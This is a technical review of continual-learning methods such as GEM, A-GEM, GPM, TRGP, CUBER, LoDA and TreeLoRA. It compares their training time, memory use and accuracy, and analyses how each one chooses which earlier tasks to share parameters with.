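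GEM computes the same N dot products that a sharing rule would need, so its running time is a useful guide to how long the comparisons would take. It doesn't decide which tasks should share parameters, since all of them share the whole network, apart from separate output layers in some experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 handwritten-digit tasks, on a CPU. Plain training took 11 seconds. GEM took 77 seconds when each task shuffled the pixels differently and 135 seconds when each task rotated the digits. GEM therefore took about 7 and 12 times as long as plain training, in the same range as the 10.5 times we would expect if each old gradient took as long to compute as a new one. The quadratic program had at most 19 unknowns, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identify computing the old gradients as the bottleneck.

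### A-GEM and its single averaged constraint

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the N constraints with one. Their method, averaged GEM, draws a random batch from the stored examples of all earlier tasks and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

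This takes one extra backward pass however many tasks there are, and it doesn't require solving a quadratic program. The table gives GPU training times and average final accuracy, including those for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Method | Shuffled digits: time | Shuffled digits: accuracy | CIFAR-100: time | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
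|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 186 s | 47.9% | 105 s | 42.9% |
| EWC | 403 s | 68.3% | 250 s | 42.4% |
| GEM | 3,442 s | 89.5% | 5,238 s | 61.2% |
| A-GEM | 477 s | 89.1% | 449 s | 62.3% |

Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but by their own timings it was 7 times faster on the digits and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100. After subtracting the time for plain training, A-GEM's overhead was 11 and 15 times smaller than GEM's. EWC was slower than GEM in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments but much faster than GEM in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking of methods depends on the hardware and the code.

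On CIFAR-100, A-GEM's reference batch held up to 1,300 images, enough for the entire memory of 65 images from each of 20 tasks. A-GEM could therefore process every stored image at each step, as GEM did, and still run 12 times faster. Much of GEM's running time comes from handling each earlier task's gradient separately, but a designer choosing which earlier task to share parameters with needs those separate gradients. For example, if two earlier tasks have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is (1, 0), so A-GEM would accept a new gradient of (1, 0) even though it directly opposes the second task's gradient.

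This averaging increased forgetting on stored examples. On CIFAR-100, the worst-hit task lost 15 percentage points of accuracy on its stored images with A-GEM and 5 with GEM. On test images, the losses were 15 and 14 points, so GEM's stricter guarantee gave little extra protection on new data.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tried checking one randomly chosen earlier task at each step. This keeps the gradients separate and requires one extra pass, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 56.2%. TreeLoRA also computes one earlier gradient at a time, but it uses the results so far to choose the next task.

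They also found that, as tasks accumulated, GEM's gradient violated at least one constraint at almost every step. Near-zero cosines would produce this by chance. If each cosine's sign were an independent coin toss, a new gradient would avoid conflict with ten earlier tasks in only one of every 1,024 steps on average. A rule that isolates a new task whenever it conflicts with any earlier one would therefore end up isolating nearly every new task.

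### Storage for a 7-billion-parameter model

A full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so gradients for 100 tasks take 1.4 TB. The GPUs that Qian and colleagues used for language models have 80 GB of memory, enough for only five such gradients.

LoRA can reduce the memory needed to store task gradients by a factor of more than 1,600 compared with full-model gradients. For example, LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Suppose each layer has rank-8 adapters on two of its 4,096-by-4,096 projections. Each adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters, so the 64 adapters have about 4.2 million. At 2 bytes per value, one gradient takes 8.4 MB, and gradients for 100 tasks take about 0.84 GB.

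Comparing these gradients also takes little computation. Dot products with 100 of them take about 420 million multiplications, while running a single token through the model takes roughly 7 billion. Computing the gradients still takes a lot of work, because the forward and backward passes must go through all the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Skipping the gradients of the frozen weights saves at most about a third of that work.

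Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026), in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, applied GEM to rank-8 adapters on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. The projection step averaged 1.96 seconds for GEM, 0.0002 seconds for A-GEM, and 0.0022 seconds for their own version, which solves the quadratic program approximately with a few steps on the GPU. There were only three tasks, so the program never had more than two unknowns, and GEM's two seconds probably came more from an external solver and data transfers than from the difficulty of the problem. The faster solver doesn't reduce the main computation, which is one forward and one backward pass on each old task's examples.

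### GEM's training times in the TreeLoRA experiments

Qian and colleagues also found that GEM was much slower than ordinary training, this time in large pre-trained models. Their baseline trains LoRA adapters on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Plain sequential LoRA | GEM | Orthogonal gradient descent | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 10 | 694 s | 22,456 s | not reported | 4,091 s |
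| TRACE, Mistral 7B | 8 | 1,091 s | 7,937 s | 6,952 s | 52,739 s |
| TRACE, LLaMA 3.2 1B | 8 | 482 s | 1,547 s | 1,345 s | 8,893 s |
| Longer text sequence, LLaMA 3.2 1B | 15 | 721 s | 2,235 s | 1,921 s | 13,058 s |

GEM took 32 times as long as plain LoRA on the images and 7 times as long on TRACE with Mistral 7B. These ratios include more than the time spent comparing gradients. On TRACE, GEM, orthogonal gradient descent and EWC ran without LoRA adapters, so they had to update the full model. They also used a different learning rate and made fewer passes through the data, 28 over the eight tasks compared with 40 for the LoRA methods. GEM therefore took about ten times as long per pass as plain LoRA on TRACE.

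The other columns also suggest that something besides the comparisons took much of the time. Orthogonal gradient descent projects against stored gradients instead of recomputing them at every step, yet it took almost as long as GEM. EWC doesn't compare task gradients, but it took more than six times as long as GEM on Mistral 7B.

The number of tasks doesn't explain the ratios either. In a ten-task sequence, the average task has 4.5 predecessors, so if GEM's pass over each earlier task were the same size as its pass over the current one, GEM would be about 5.5 times as slow as plain training. On CIFAR-100 it was 32 times as slow. On LLaMA 3.2 1B, going from 8 tasks to 15 doubled the average number of predecessors, but GEM stayed about three times as slow as plain LoRA. The datasets differed, so this is not a controlled test, but if old-task gradients took up most of the training time, the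 slowdown should have grown.

### Computation, memory and access to old data

Running time alone may not reflect all the resources a comparison uses. Each comparison needs computation to produce gradients, memory to hold them, and some record of the earlier tasks, which may be examples, gradients or trained adapters. Methods that use less of one of these often use more of another.

| Method | Extra backward passes per check | Gradients held at once | Record of earlier tasks |
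|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing old gradients and comparing them one by one | N | 2 | Examples from every task |
| GEM | N | N + 1 | Examples from every task |
| A-GEM | 1 | 2 | Examples from every task |
| Storing each task's gradient when its training ends | 0 | N + 1 | The stored gradients |
| Computing the new task's gradient at every old adapter | N | 2 | The old adapters |

GEM stores all N gradients at once because its quadratic program uses them together. A designer who only wants cosines can compute the old gradients one at a time, discarding each after taking its dot product with the new one. This saves memory but still requires N passes.

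*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) reports memory and training time separately for a radar signal classifier that learned ten tasks. The network took 14.8 MB and the stored examples 20.1 MB. GEM needed another 148 MB for its ten gradients, while A-GEM needed 34.9 MB in total. As GEM's constraints accumulated, its time per task rose from about that of plain training to ten times as much. When the system knew which task each signal came from, GEM scored 62.8%, and replacing its projection with ordinary training on the stored examples lowered the score to 58.1%. GEM scored about 30 points lower than ordinary training on stored examples when the system had to tell all the tasks' signals apart without knowing the task.

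Keeping a method's data outside GPU memory can also slow training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) timed several methods of protecting old tasks in a language model with rank-256 adapters. EWC and similar methods took 1.78 to 1.91 seconds per step, compared with 1.70 for unprotected training, but their penalties needed about 7 GB of extra GPU memory, and 17 GB in one case. Moving this data to the computer's main memory slowed them to between 5.4 and 9.2 seconds per step.

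Access to old data is often the hardest constraint, and for text it has little to do with storage space. A hundred examples of 1,024 tokens, at four bytes per token, take about 0.4 MB, or a twentieth of the space of one LoRA gradient in the example above. Designers without old examples have to use what remains from earlier training, such as adapters or compact summaries like the subspaces that gradient projection methods store. TreeLoRA uses the old adapters, and its search avoids the N backward passes needed to check all of them.

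## Choosing earlier tasks by gradient projection

A layer's gradient is a combination of the inputs the layer received. A designer can therefore compare a new task's gradient with a record of an old task's inputs, without computing the old task's gradient. This takes one backward pass on the new task's data, whereas recomputing the gradients of N old tasks would take N passes. The records come from Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), a method for preventing forgetting that other researchers later adapted to choose which earlier tasks a new task should draw on.

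### Storing the directions of old inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from a single layer that computes Wx. If the loss is ½‖Wx − y‖², its gradient with respect to W is

(Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where δ is the error. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. In a deeper network δ becomes the error signal that comes back from the later layers, but the rows are still multiples of the layer's input. For a batch, they are combinations of the batch's inputs.

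If the rows of an update ΔW are perpendicular to every input x that the layer receives on task A, then ΔWx = 0 and the layer's output on task A doesn't change. If this is true of every layer, the network's output on task A doesn't change either. This argument works for steps of any size, whereas the first-order result about dot products needs small steps.

GPM applies it to each layer separately:

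1. After training on a task, run a random sample of its examples through the network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of R. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the inputs' total squared length lies along each.
3. Keep the smallest number of leading directions that together cover a chosen share ε of that total, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
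4. While training on later tasks, replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, which removes the part along the stored directions.

After each later task, GPM subtracts from the new inputs the part that the stored directions already cover, decomposes the remainder, and adds enough new directions to reach ε again.

Suppose a task's inputs to a layer are (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). The three axes carry 9, 1 and 0.01 of the total squared length. With ε = 0.95, GPM stores the first two axes, because the first alone covers only 90%. A gradient row of (4, −2, 5) from a later task then becomes (0, 0, 5). With ε = 0.85, GPM would store only the first axis, and the row would become (0, −2, 5). The new task could then change the weights in more directions, but training on it would change the old task's output for (0, 1, 0).

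On ten tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digits differently, Saha and colleagues report 93.9% average accuracy for GPM and 83.4% for GEM. GPM trained in 245 seconds, compared with 1,639 for GEM and 1,658 for orthogonal gradient descent. It also used about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent. The decomposition runs once per task and took 6% of the training time or less on three of the four benchmarks.

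The number of stored directions cannot exceed the number of inputs to a layer, so memory use is bounded however many tasks arrive. But as tasks accumulate, the network runs out of free directions. GPM had used 78% of its capacity after five dissimilar image datasets, and 76% after twenty tasks drawn from one image collection. Saha and colleagues warn that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of tasks as different as those five datasets.

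*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) applies the procedure to LoRA adapters, but it decomposes a snapshot of each task's gradients, whereas GPM decomposes layer inputs.

### Choosing tasks with one backward pass

GPM blocks weight changes along the directions stored for old tasks, even when the new task is nearly identical to an old one, which is when those changes would help the new task most. *TRGP* (trust region gradient projection; Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the stored directions to find such old tasks and reuse their weights.

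Let G be the new task's gradient for one layer, computed on a single batch at the weights the previous task left behind. Let B_j hold the stored directions of old task j for that layer. The part of G that lies along them is GB_jB_jᵀ, and task j qualifies as related if

‖GB_jB_jᵀ‖ ≥ ε‖G‖

This ε is a different threshold from GPM's. When G has a single row, the ratio of the two lengths is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the old task's subspace, so Lin and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 admits angles up to 60°. TRGP selects the two qualifying tasks with the largest projections. It chooses separately for each layer, so a new task can draw on one earlier task in the early layers and another in the later ones.

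The condition doesn't use the old task's gradient. TRGP runs one forward and one backward pass for the new task, then compares the result with each old task using only matrix multiplications. The stored input directions also stay accurate longer than stored gradients would. Inputs, unlike gradients, don't shrink to zero when a network has learned a task. Because later updates are perpendicular to the old inputs, each layer keeps passing nearly the same values to the next one, so the directions stored for an old task stay roughly correct.

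But a large projection can arise by chance. If an old task's directions span k of a layer's d input dimensions, the projection of a random gradient is about √(k/d) times the gradient's length. An unrelated old task that spans more than a quarter of the dimensions would usually pass a threshold of 0.5 on this ratio. Choosing the tasks with the largest projections also favours old tasks with many stored directions.

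The projection ratio can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether two tasks' gradients would change the weights in the same or opposite directions. In an example from Lin and colleagues, task 1 has inputs x with labels y, and task 2 has the same labels with inputs −x. The inputs span the same subspace, so the projection condition holds with a ratio of 1, but the best weights for task 2 are the negative of those for task 1. In a single linear layer with squared loss and zero weights, task 1's gradient is −yxᵀ and task 2's is yxᵀ, so their cosine is −1. In terms of Hiratani's model, the projection reflects input similarity but not output similarity.

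TRGP gets around this by never changing the old weights along the old directions. It gives the new task its own small square matrix Q, with one row and one column for each stored direction, and uses the weights

W − WBBᵀ + WBQBᵀ

for that task. With Q equal to the identity matrix, where training starts, this is just W. In the example, Q = −I turns the old weights into exactly the ones task 2 needs, while task 1 goes on using W. The rest of W, in directions no old task uses, trains as it does under GPM. Q can only recombine outputs that the old weights already produce, and the system must know which task an input comes from to apply the right Q.

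### TRGP's accuracy in 2022

Lin and colleagues tested TRGP on small networks trained from scratch. The figures below are average final accuracies from 2022. "Five datasets" is a sequence of small image collections (CIFAR-10, MNIST digits, house numbers, letters and clothing), and miniImageNet contains photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | Shuffled digits, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Five datasets | miniImageNet, 20 tasks |
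|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 83.6% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 57.2% |
| GPM | 93.9% | 72.5% | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| TRGP | 96.3% | 74.5% | 93.6% | 61.8% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 96.7% | 79.6% | 91.5% | 69.5% |

On CIFAR-100, TRGP and GPM both forgot only 0.9 points, so TRGP's whole gain over GPM came from learning each new task better. On the three benchmarks that Lin and colleagues timed, TRGP took 21% to 65% longer to train than GPM but less time than A-GEM.

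The threshold had little effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy, which was 74.5% at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 and 74.3% at 0.7. The two largest projections usually belonged to the same tasks at each threshold. Reusing one old task per layer instead of two gave 74.0%. Choosing the same old tasks for every layer, rather than choosing them separately for each layer, lowered accuracy to 73.3%.

On the five datasets, almost every layer learning to classify clothing picked the digits or the letters over CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, a sensible choice. The whole-network version always picked the two most recent tasks. The order of the datasets is unrelated to their similarity, which suggests that the whole-network projection reflected something else.

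None of these ablations replaced the chosen tasks with random ones. TRGP also gives each new task extra trainable matrices, which GPM lacks, and these might have improved results regardless of which old tasks were chosen. The experiments show that scaled reuse works, but not how much the projection test contributes.

### Testing whether a change would help the old task

CUBER (continual learning with backward knowledge transfer) adds the missing check on sign. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, keep TRGP's projection condition and also store each task's gradient when its training ends. They then compute the cosine between the stored gradient of task j and the new task's gradient, layer by layer, which leads to three cases:

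- If the projection is small, the tasks use different inputs, and CUBER trains the new task perpendicular to the old directions, as GPM does.
- If the projection is large but the cosine is below a threshold ε₂, CUBER leaves the old weights alone and reuses them through a scaling matrix, as TRGP does.
- If the projection is large and the cosine is at least ε₂, CUBER also lets the new task change the old weights, with a penalty on how far they move.

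Even related tasks usually have different best weights, so a change that helps the old task at first may later harm it. CUBER therefore rechecks the cosine at every training step and freezes the old weights again once it drops below ε₂.

CUBER doesn't need the old data, but its stored gradients have the same weaknesses as any gradient taken at the end of training. They go out of date even when updates are perpendicular, because a gradient depends on both the values passed forward through the network and the error signals passed back, and perpendicular updates preserve only the forward values on old inputs.

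For CUBER, Lin and colleagues prove that the old task's loss ends no higher than it began if the cosine between the new task's gradient and the old task's gradient g₁ stays above ε₂ throughout and the step size is at most 4ε₂‖g₁‖/(HBk^1.5). Here k is the number of steps, H bounds the curvature of the losses, and B bounds the length of the gradients. The weights can therefore move by at most 4ε₂‖g₁‖/(H√k) over the k steps. As with the rule of Du and colleagues, this limit shrinks with the old task's gradient and is zero at an exact minimum.

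CUBER slightly raised average accuracy on earlier tasks, by 0.13 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 on miniImageNet, whereas TRGP lowered it by 0.9 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues describe this as the first such improvement on these benchmarks in a network of fixed size without stored examples. CUBER's final accuracy was 75.5% on CIFAR-100, 62.7% on miniImageNet, 93.5% on the five datasets and 97.3% on the shuffled digits, where joint training reached 96.7%. However, the scaling matrices belong to individual tasks, so CUBER seems to need to know each image's task, which the joint network did not.

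Lin and colleagues tested how well the check identifies related tasks by dividing 50 CIFAR-100 classes into seven tasks, four of which shared five classes with an earlier one. For three of these four, the earlier task that CUBER selected in the most layers was the one with the shared classes. One of the three had only one earlier task to choose from, so it doesn't test the selection, and two correct out of the other three cases is too small a sample to say much. In the case CUBER got wrong, the task shared classes with the one just before it, but CUBER selected the first task. They attribute this mistake to noise in the gradient, which is computed from a single batch.

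Raising ε₂ from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.5 reduced the gain on old tasks from 0.22 points to 0.03 and then 0.01, but final accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 75.5% and 75.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute part of CUBER's advantage over TRGP to letting the new task change old weights. With ε₂ at 0.5, the new task has almost no freedom to do so, so something else must explain most of the one-point advantage.

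### Results since 2022

On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues list later accuracies of 75.5% to 76.2% for TRGP combined with three newer techniques. This is a modest improvement on TRGP's original 74.5%, and the networks were still small.

Changing the network made a bigger difference. Peng and colleagues got 76.8% with plain GPM in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern image network. Adding a penalty that keeps a few directions from dominating each weight matrix, together with their own projection for backward signals, raised that to 86.3%. The same additions to a 2023 successor of GPM gave 87.4%. They report no TRGP run in ConvNeXt, so it is unknown whether choosing earlier tasks still helps there.

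The ConvNeXt runs also show that GPM protects earlier tasks less completely than the argument about perpendicular updates suggests. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, GPM lost an average of 18 points on earlier tasks. It had initially learned each task much better, so it had more accuracy to lose.

### Deciding at which depth tasks stop sharing

Which tasks share an adapter in a pre-trained network can depend on depth as well as on the tasks themselves. In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation*, Gangwar, Rangi and colleagues (2026) train several tasks together. All the tasks share one LoRA adapter in the early layers, groups of similar tasks share adapters in the middle layers, and each task has its own in the last layers. Once tasks stop sharing an adapter, they do not share one again in later layers.

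They measure similarity before creating any adapters. They attach a new output module for each task to the frozen pre-trained network and train only those modules, so that the modules' random starting weights don't distort the cosines. They then compute the gradients of individual examples with respect to the pre-trained weights and average the cosine over pairs of examples from the two tasks. Before taking each cosine, they divide both gradients' entries for each parameter by the sum of those two entries' absolute values, so that each parameter counts about equally regardless of the size of its gradient. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0.98, become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.

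Each task's score is its average similarity to the other tasks in its group, or zero if it is alone. An exhaustive search finds the grouping with the highest total score for the last shared layers, and the algorithm then merges groups step by step towards the input. The designer sets the number of groups at each depth by hand, according to how much computation is available.

Gangwar and colleagues tested this on two collections of photographs, PASCAL and NYUD-v2. The four PASCAL tasks are to label objects, human body parts and the most prominent region, and to estimate surface orientation. The three NYUD-v2 tasks are to label objects and to estimate depth and surface orientation. The table gives the average relative gain over fully training a separate network for each task. Every row has the same number of trainable parameters.

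| Arrangement of adapters | PASCAL | NYUD-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| One set shared by all tasks | +1.36% | −1.54% |
| A separate set for each task | +3.36% | −0.63% |
| Groups chosen by gradient similarity | +3.97% | −0.12% |
| The same groups with two tasks swapped | +3.14% | −0.90% |

The last row is an ablation of the grouping. Swapping two tasks between groups lowered the result by about 0.8 points on each dataset, leaving it below that of fully separate adapters. Partial sharing therefore helped only when the right tasks were grouped together, at least in this configuration. With adapters on the attention layers alone, the swapped groups did about as well as separate adapters or slightly better.

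This is more direct evidence than TRGP's ablations, because it changes only the partners and keeps the architecture fixed. But the comparison makes only one swap per dataset. With so few tasks, Gangwar and colleagues could have tried every grouping and checked whether the highest-scoring one performed best.

The similarities were stable. Different random seeds, a subset of the training data and a second pre-trained network all gave the same groups on PASCAL. Running all four PASCAL tasks on an image took 50 billion multiply-add operations with grouped adapters, compared with 74 billion with separate adapters and 21 billion with one shared set.

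This experiment didn't involve learning tasks in sequence, but measuring gradients at a frozen network would suit continual learning, because the weights don't change and the gradients from earlier tasks stay valid. Storing those gradients would take a lot of space, though. The normalisation depends on both examples in a pair, so one average gradient per task isn't enough, and a single example's gradient over the network's roughly 28 million pre-trained weights takes about 112 MB at four bytes per number. Gangwar and colleagues acknowledge that the exhaustive search also becomes impractical with many tasks.

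### Shared and isolated LoRA subspaces

GPM and several later LoRA methods send a new task's updates into directions that old tasks barely use. In *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that in a pre-trained network the new task may barely use those directions either. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the directions that carried almost none of the old tasks' input carried a nearly equal, small share of the new task's input. Training in those directions is safe for the old tasks but does little for the new one.

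Their method, LoDA, relies on a property of LoRA. If the thin matrix that multiplies the input x first, here called P, stays fixed and only the other one trains, one gradient step changes the layer's output by

−η‖Px‖² ∂L/∂y

where ∂L/∂y is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The size of the change depends on ‖Px‖², the energy of the input along the directions in P. Choosing P therefore determines which tasks an update will affect, before any training on the new task.

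LoDA gives each layer two adapters. The general adapter uses the directions with the most energy from old and new tasks combined, and the isolated adapter uses those with the highest ratio of new energy to old. Suppose the old tasks have energies of 90, 1 and 0.1 along three directions and the new task has 90, 5 and 0.1. A method that chooses the direction old tasks use least would pick the third, where the new task's energy is also only 0.1. LoDA would assign the first direction to the general adapter and the second, where the ratio is 5, to the isolated one.

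After training, LoDA adds the isolated update to the network's weights unchanged and shrinks the general update. The factor for each direction is

λe_new / (λe_new + e_old)

where e_new and e_old are the new and old energies along it and λ is 3. If all tasks have equal energy there, the second task keeps 75% of its general update and the tenth keeps 25%. He and colleagues give an example from ImageNet-A in which a small step along the general update lowered the first task's loss and the full step raised it considerably.

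Like TRGP's projection, the shrinking formula does not distinguish helpful changes to the old tasks' outputs from harmful ones. It treats every change as an error, so it shrinks a helpful update as much as a harmful one with the same energies. LoDA does encourage agreement between gradients within the new task, by splitting each batch into two halves with different classes and training on one half after a small trial step on the other. This technique has the same aim as the training method of Riemer and colleagues, and it added 0.3 to 1.9 points.

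He and colleagues tested LoDA on a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large image collection. The system had to recognise all the classes without being told which task an image came from. On ten-task CIFAR-100 it reached 90.5%, well above the 2022 figures for TRGP and CUBER even though this test is harder, but much of the difference comes from pre-training. The ablations on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renderings, separate the parts of the method, in each case without the gradient-agreement step:

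| Adapters in each layer | Final accuracy on ImageNet-R, 10 tasks |
|---|---|
| One ordinary LoRA adapter | 72.1% |
| Isolated only, with random directions | 68.2% |
| Isolated only, with directions little used by old tasks (InfLoRA's method) | 75.2% |
| Isolated only, with the highest new-to-old ratio | 79.2% |
| General only | 79.2% |
| General and isolated | 81.1% |

This experiment included a comparison with random directions, which TRGP's experiments lacked, and the choice of directions made an 11-point difference. The general adapter alone did as well as the isolated adapter alone, so in a pre-trained network a scaled-down shared update can work as well as a separated one. He and colleagues also found that the isolated directions carried more of the new task's input in deeper layers, which fits Gangwar and colleagues' design, where tasks separate towards the output.

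LoDA records the old tasks in one running total of input statistics per layer, which takes 27 MB for the whole network regardless of how many tasks it has learned. LoDA can separate shared directions from new ones, but it can't identify a particular earlier task whose adapter the new task should reuse, because the total doesn't record which task a direction came from.

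## TreeLoRA: searching earlier tasks with one gradient at a time

Like TRGP, TreeLoRA looks for the earlier task most similar to the new one, but it does this during training on the new task and checks only one earlier task at each step. Qian and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The method sorts the earlier tasks into a tree, uses a search algorithm to choose which one to check next, and adds a penalty to the training loss based on the result. At test time, the system receives inputs without task labels.

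### The tree of adapters

Each leaf of the tree is one task, each node above the leaves is a group of similar tasks, and the root contains all of them. Levels of the tree correspond to network depth, so nodes near the root hold early-layer adapters shared by many tasks, and nodes near the leaves hold late-layer adapters used by few, much as in Gangwar and colleagues' design.

For an earlier task k, let g_k be the average gradient of the loss on the new task's data, at the weights w_k that task k left behind. Two tasks i and j can share a node if

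‖g_i − g_j‖₁ ≤ δ

At each split, the algorithm sets δ to the median L1 distance between the tasks' gradients and their group's mean gradient, which divides the group into two parts of about equal size.

Splitting a group of tasks at the median distance from their mean gradient divides it in half whether the tasks are nearly identical or unrelated. It can also group tasks whose gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose four tasks have one-parameter gradients of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their mean is 0 and their distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the median distance is 2. If the split separates tasks below the median from tasks above it, −1 and 1 form one group and −3 and 3 the other.

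When a task ends, the algorithm adds its adapter as a leaf on the nearest branch. If the tree outgrows its storage budget, the algorithm merges the closest adapters. At test time, the network uses only the most recently learned adapter, so the tree can reduce forgetting only by changing how that adapter trains. Giving a task its own branch therefore does not protect it the way a frozen adapter used only for that task would.

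### Checking one earlier task per step

Qian and colleagues treat the choice of which earlier task to check as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each earlier task is a machine, or arm. Playing arm k means computing the gradient of the current examples at the weights w_k and measuring how much it differs from the gradient at the current weights, which training needs anyway. A smaller difference is better. In principle, each step therefore needs one extra gradient instead of N.

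The algorithm always checks the task with the smallest lower confidence bound. For a single task k, the bound is

LCB_k = μ̂_k − 2√(ln t / n_k)

where μ̂_k is the average difference found so far for task k, n_k is the number of times the algorithm has checked it, and t is the current step. The second term is large for tasks with few checks, so a task that looked distant once by bad luck gets another chance.

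A group of tasks also has a bound, which lets the search skip whole branches. The printed formula takes the maximum of a single quantity, the lowest bound among the group's children minus δ. This is probably a misprint for the larger of two valid bounds, the lowest bound among the children and the group's own bound minus δ. The algorithm computes the bounds separately for each layer.

The table shows the steps of the search with three earlier tasks and no groups. The algorithm first checks each task once and finds differences of 2.0, 2.6 and 5.0.

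| Step | Bound for task 1 | Bound for task 2 | Bound for task 3 | Task checked | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 2.65 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 2.46 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 2.32 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 2.21 | 1 | … |

At step 5, task 1 has a lower average than task 2 (2.5 against 2.6), but the algorithm checks task 2 because it has checked that task only once. Task 2's average then falls to 2.3. If the averages of tasks 1 and 2 stay the same after that, the algorithm doesn't check task 3 a second time until about step 28.

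The example works because the differences are a few units in size. The 2 in the formula suits quantities that vary by about 1, but an L1 difference summed over millions of adapter parameters has no natural scale. If every difference in the example were 100 times as large, the second term would hardly matter, and the algorithm would check task 1 again at step 5 and for the rest of training, even though task 2 is closer. If the differences were 100 times smaller, the second term would dominate, and the algorithm would check all three tasks almost equally often for hundreds of steps.

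A clever search also matters less when there are few tasks. On TRACE, the last task has seven predecessors. One pass through 5,000 examples in batches of 4 takes 1,250 steps, so rotating through the predecessors, one per step, would check each about 180 times.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

The theoretical guarantee concerns only the search. Regret is the total of the differences found over T steps, minus the total that always checking the closest task would have given. Qian and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T,

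regret ≤ O( √(T |J| log(NT/|J|)) + (δ^c / η^(2+c)) log(NT/η²) )

Here η is a tolerance, and |J| is the number of tasks whose average difference is within η of the smallest. The constant c equals log 2 / log(1/γ), where γ is a number below 1 that describes how quickly groups become tighter at deeper levels of the tree.

A search that ignores the tree has a bound of about √(TN log T). If |J|, δ and η stay constant as tasks accumulate, TreeLoRA's bound is about √(T log(NT)). With T = 1,000, increasing N from 10 to 1,000 tasks multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by about 1.2.

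The proof assumes that the tree is smooth, meaning that if a node at depth d has a difference within η of the best, every task below it has a difference within δγ^d of the node's. Groups must therefore become tighter by a constant factor at each level. Qian and colleagues argue that the tree has this property because it groups tasks with similar gradients, but the median split does not limit how different two tasks in a group can be.

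The standard analysis also treats each task's average difference as fixed. The new task's weights move at every step, so the differences change, but μ̂_k averages over all past checks. If training on the new task starts from the previous task's adapter, the difference from that task is zero at the first step. The search would then favour the most recent task for a while, even if the two tasks have little in common. TRGP's whole-network version always chose the two most recent tasks, possibly for a related reason.

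### What the difference measures

Qian and colleagues write the difference in two ways. The search uses the signed sum of the entries of the gradient difference, while the tree uses the L1 norm. The penalty formula sets the absolute value of the signed sum equal to the L1 norm, which is true only if all the entries have the same sign. For a gradient difference of (3, −3), the signed sum is 0 and the L1 norm is 6. For (−5, −5), the signed sum is −10, so a search for the smallest value would rank that task as closer than one with an identical gradient.

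The guarantee requires each check to be right on average. The signed sum, which isn't a distance, meets this condition because random errors in both directions cancel out. The L1 norm doesn't, because noise tends to make entries larger in absolute value, so the theorem fits only the signed sum.

The comparison needs no old data, and because both gradients come from the same examples, much of the sampling noise cancels.

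However, a small gradient difference does not mean that the old task's weights suit the new task. Suppose the new task's loss is half the squared distance to (1, 0) and the current weights are (0, 0), where the gradient is (−1, 0). One earlier task left weights of (1, 0), where the gradient is zero and the L1 difference is 1. Another left weights of (0, 0.2), where the gradient is (−1, 0.2) and the difference is 0.2. TreeLoRA would choose the second task, although the first task's weights minimize the new task's loss.

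The gradient difference also contains no information about the old task's loss. When the weights are close together, it is approximately H_n(w_n − w_k), where H_n is the Hessian of the new task's loss, but forgetting depends on the curvature of the old task's loss. Suppose the old task's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter, and the new task's loss is flat in that direction. If training moves only that parameter, by 1, the gradient difference is zero, but the old task's loss rises by 5. TreeLoRA therefore doesn't test whether updating the old parameters would harm the old task.

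TreeLoRA uses the same quantity as a penalty, adding λ‖g_n − g_k‖₁ to the loss at each step, where g_n is the gradient at the current weights and k is the task it has just checked. If the new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the penalty equals λ‖w_n − w_k‖₁, which pulls every parameter back towards its value after task k. EWC also pulls weights back, but it pulls hardest on those to which the old task is most sensitive.

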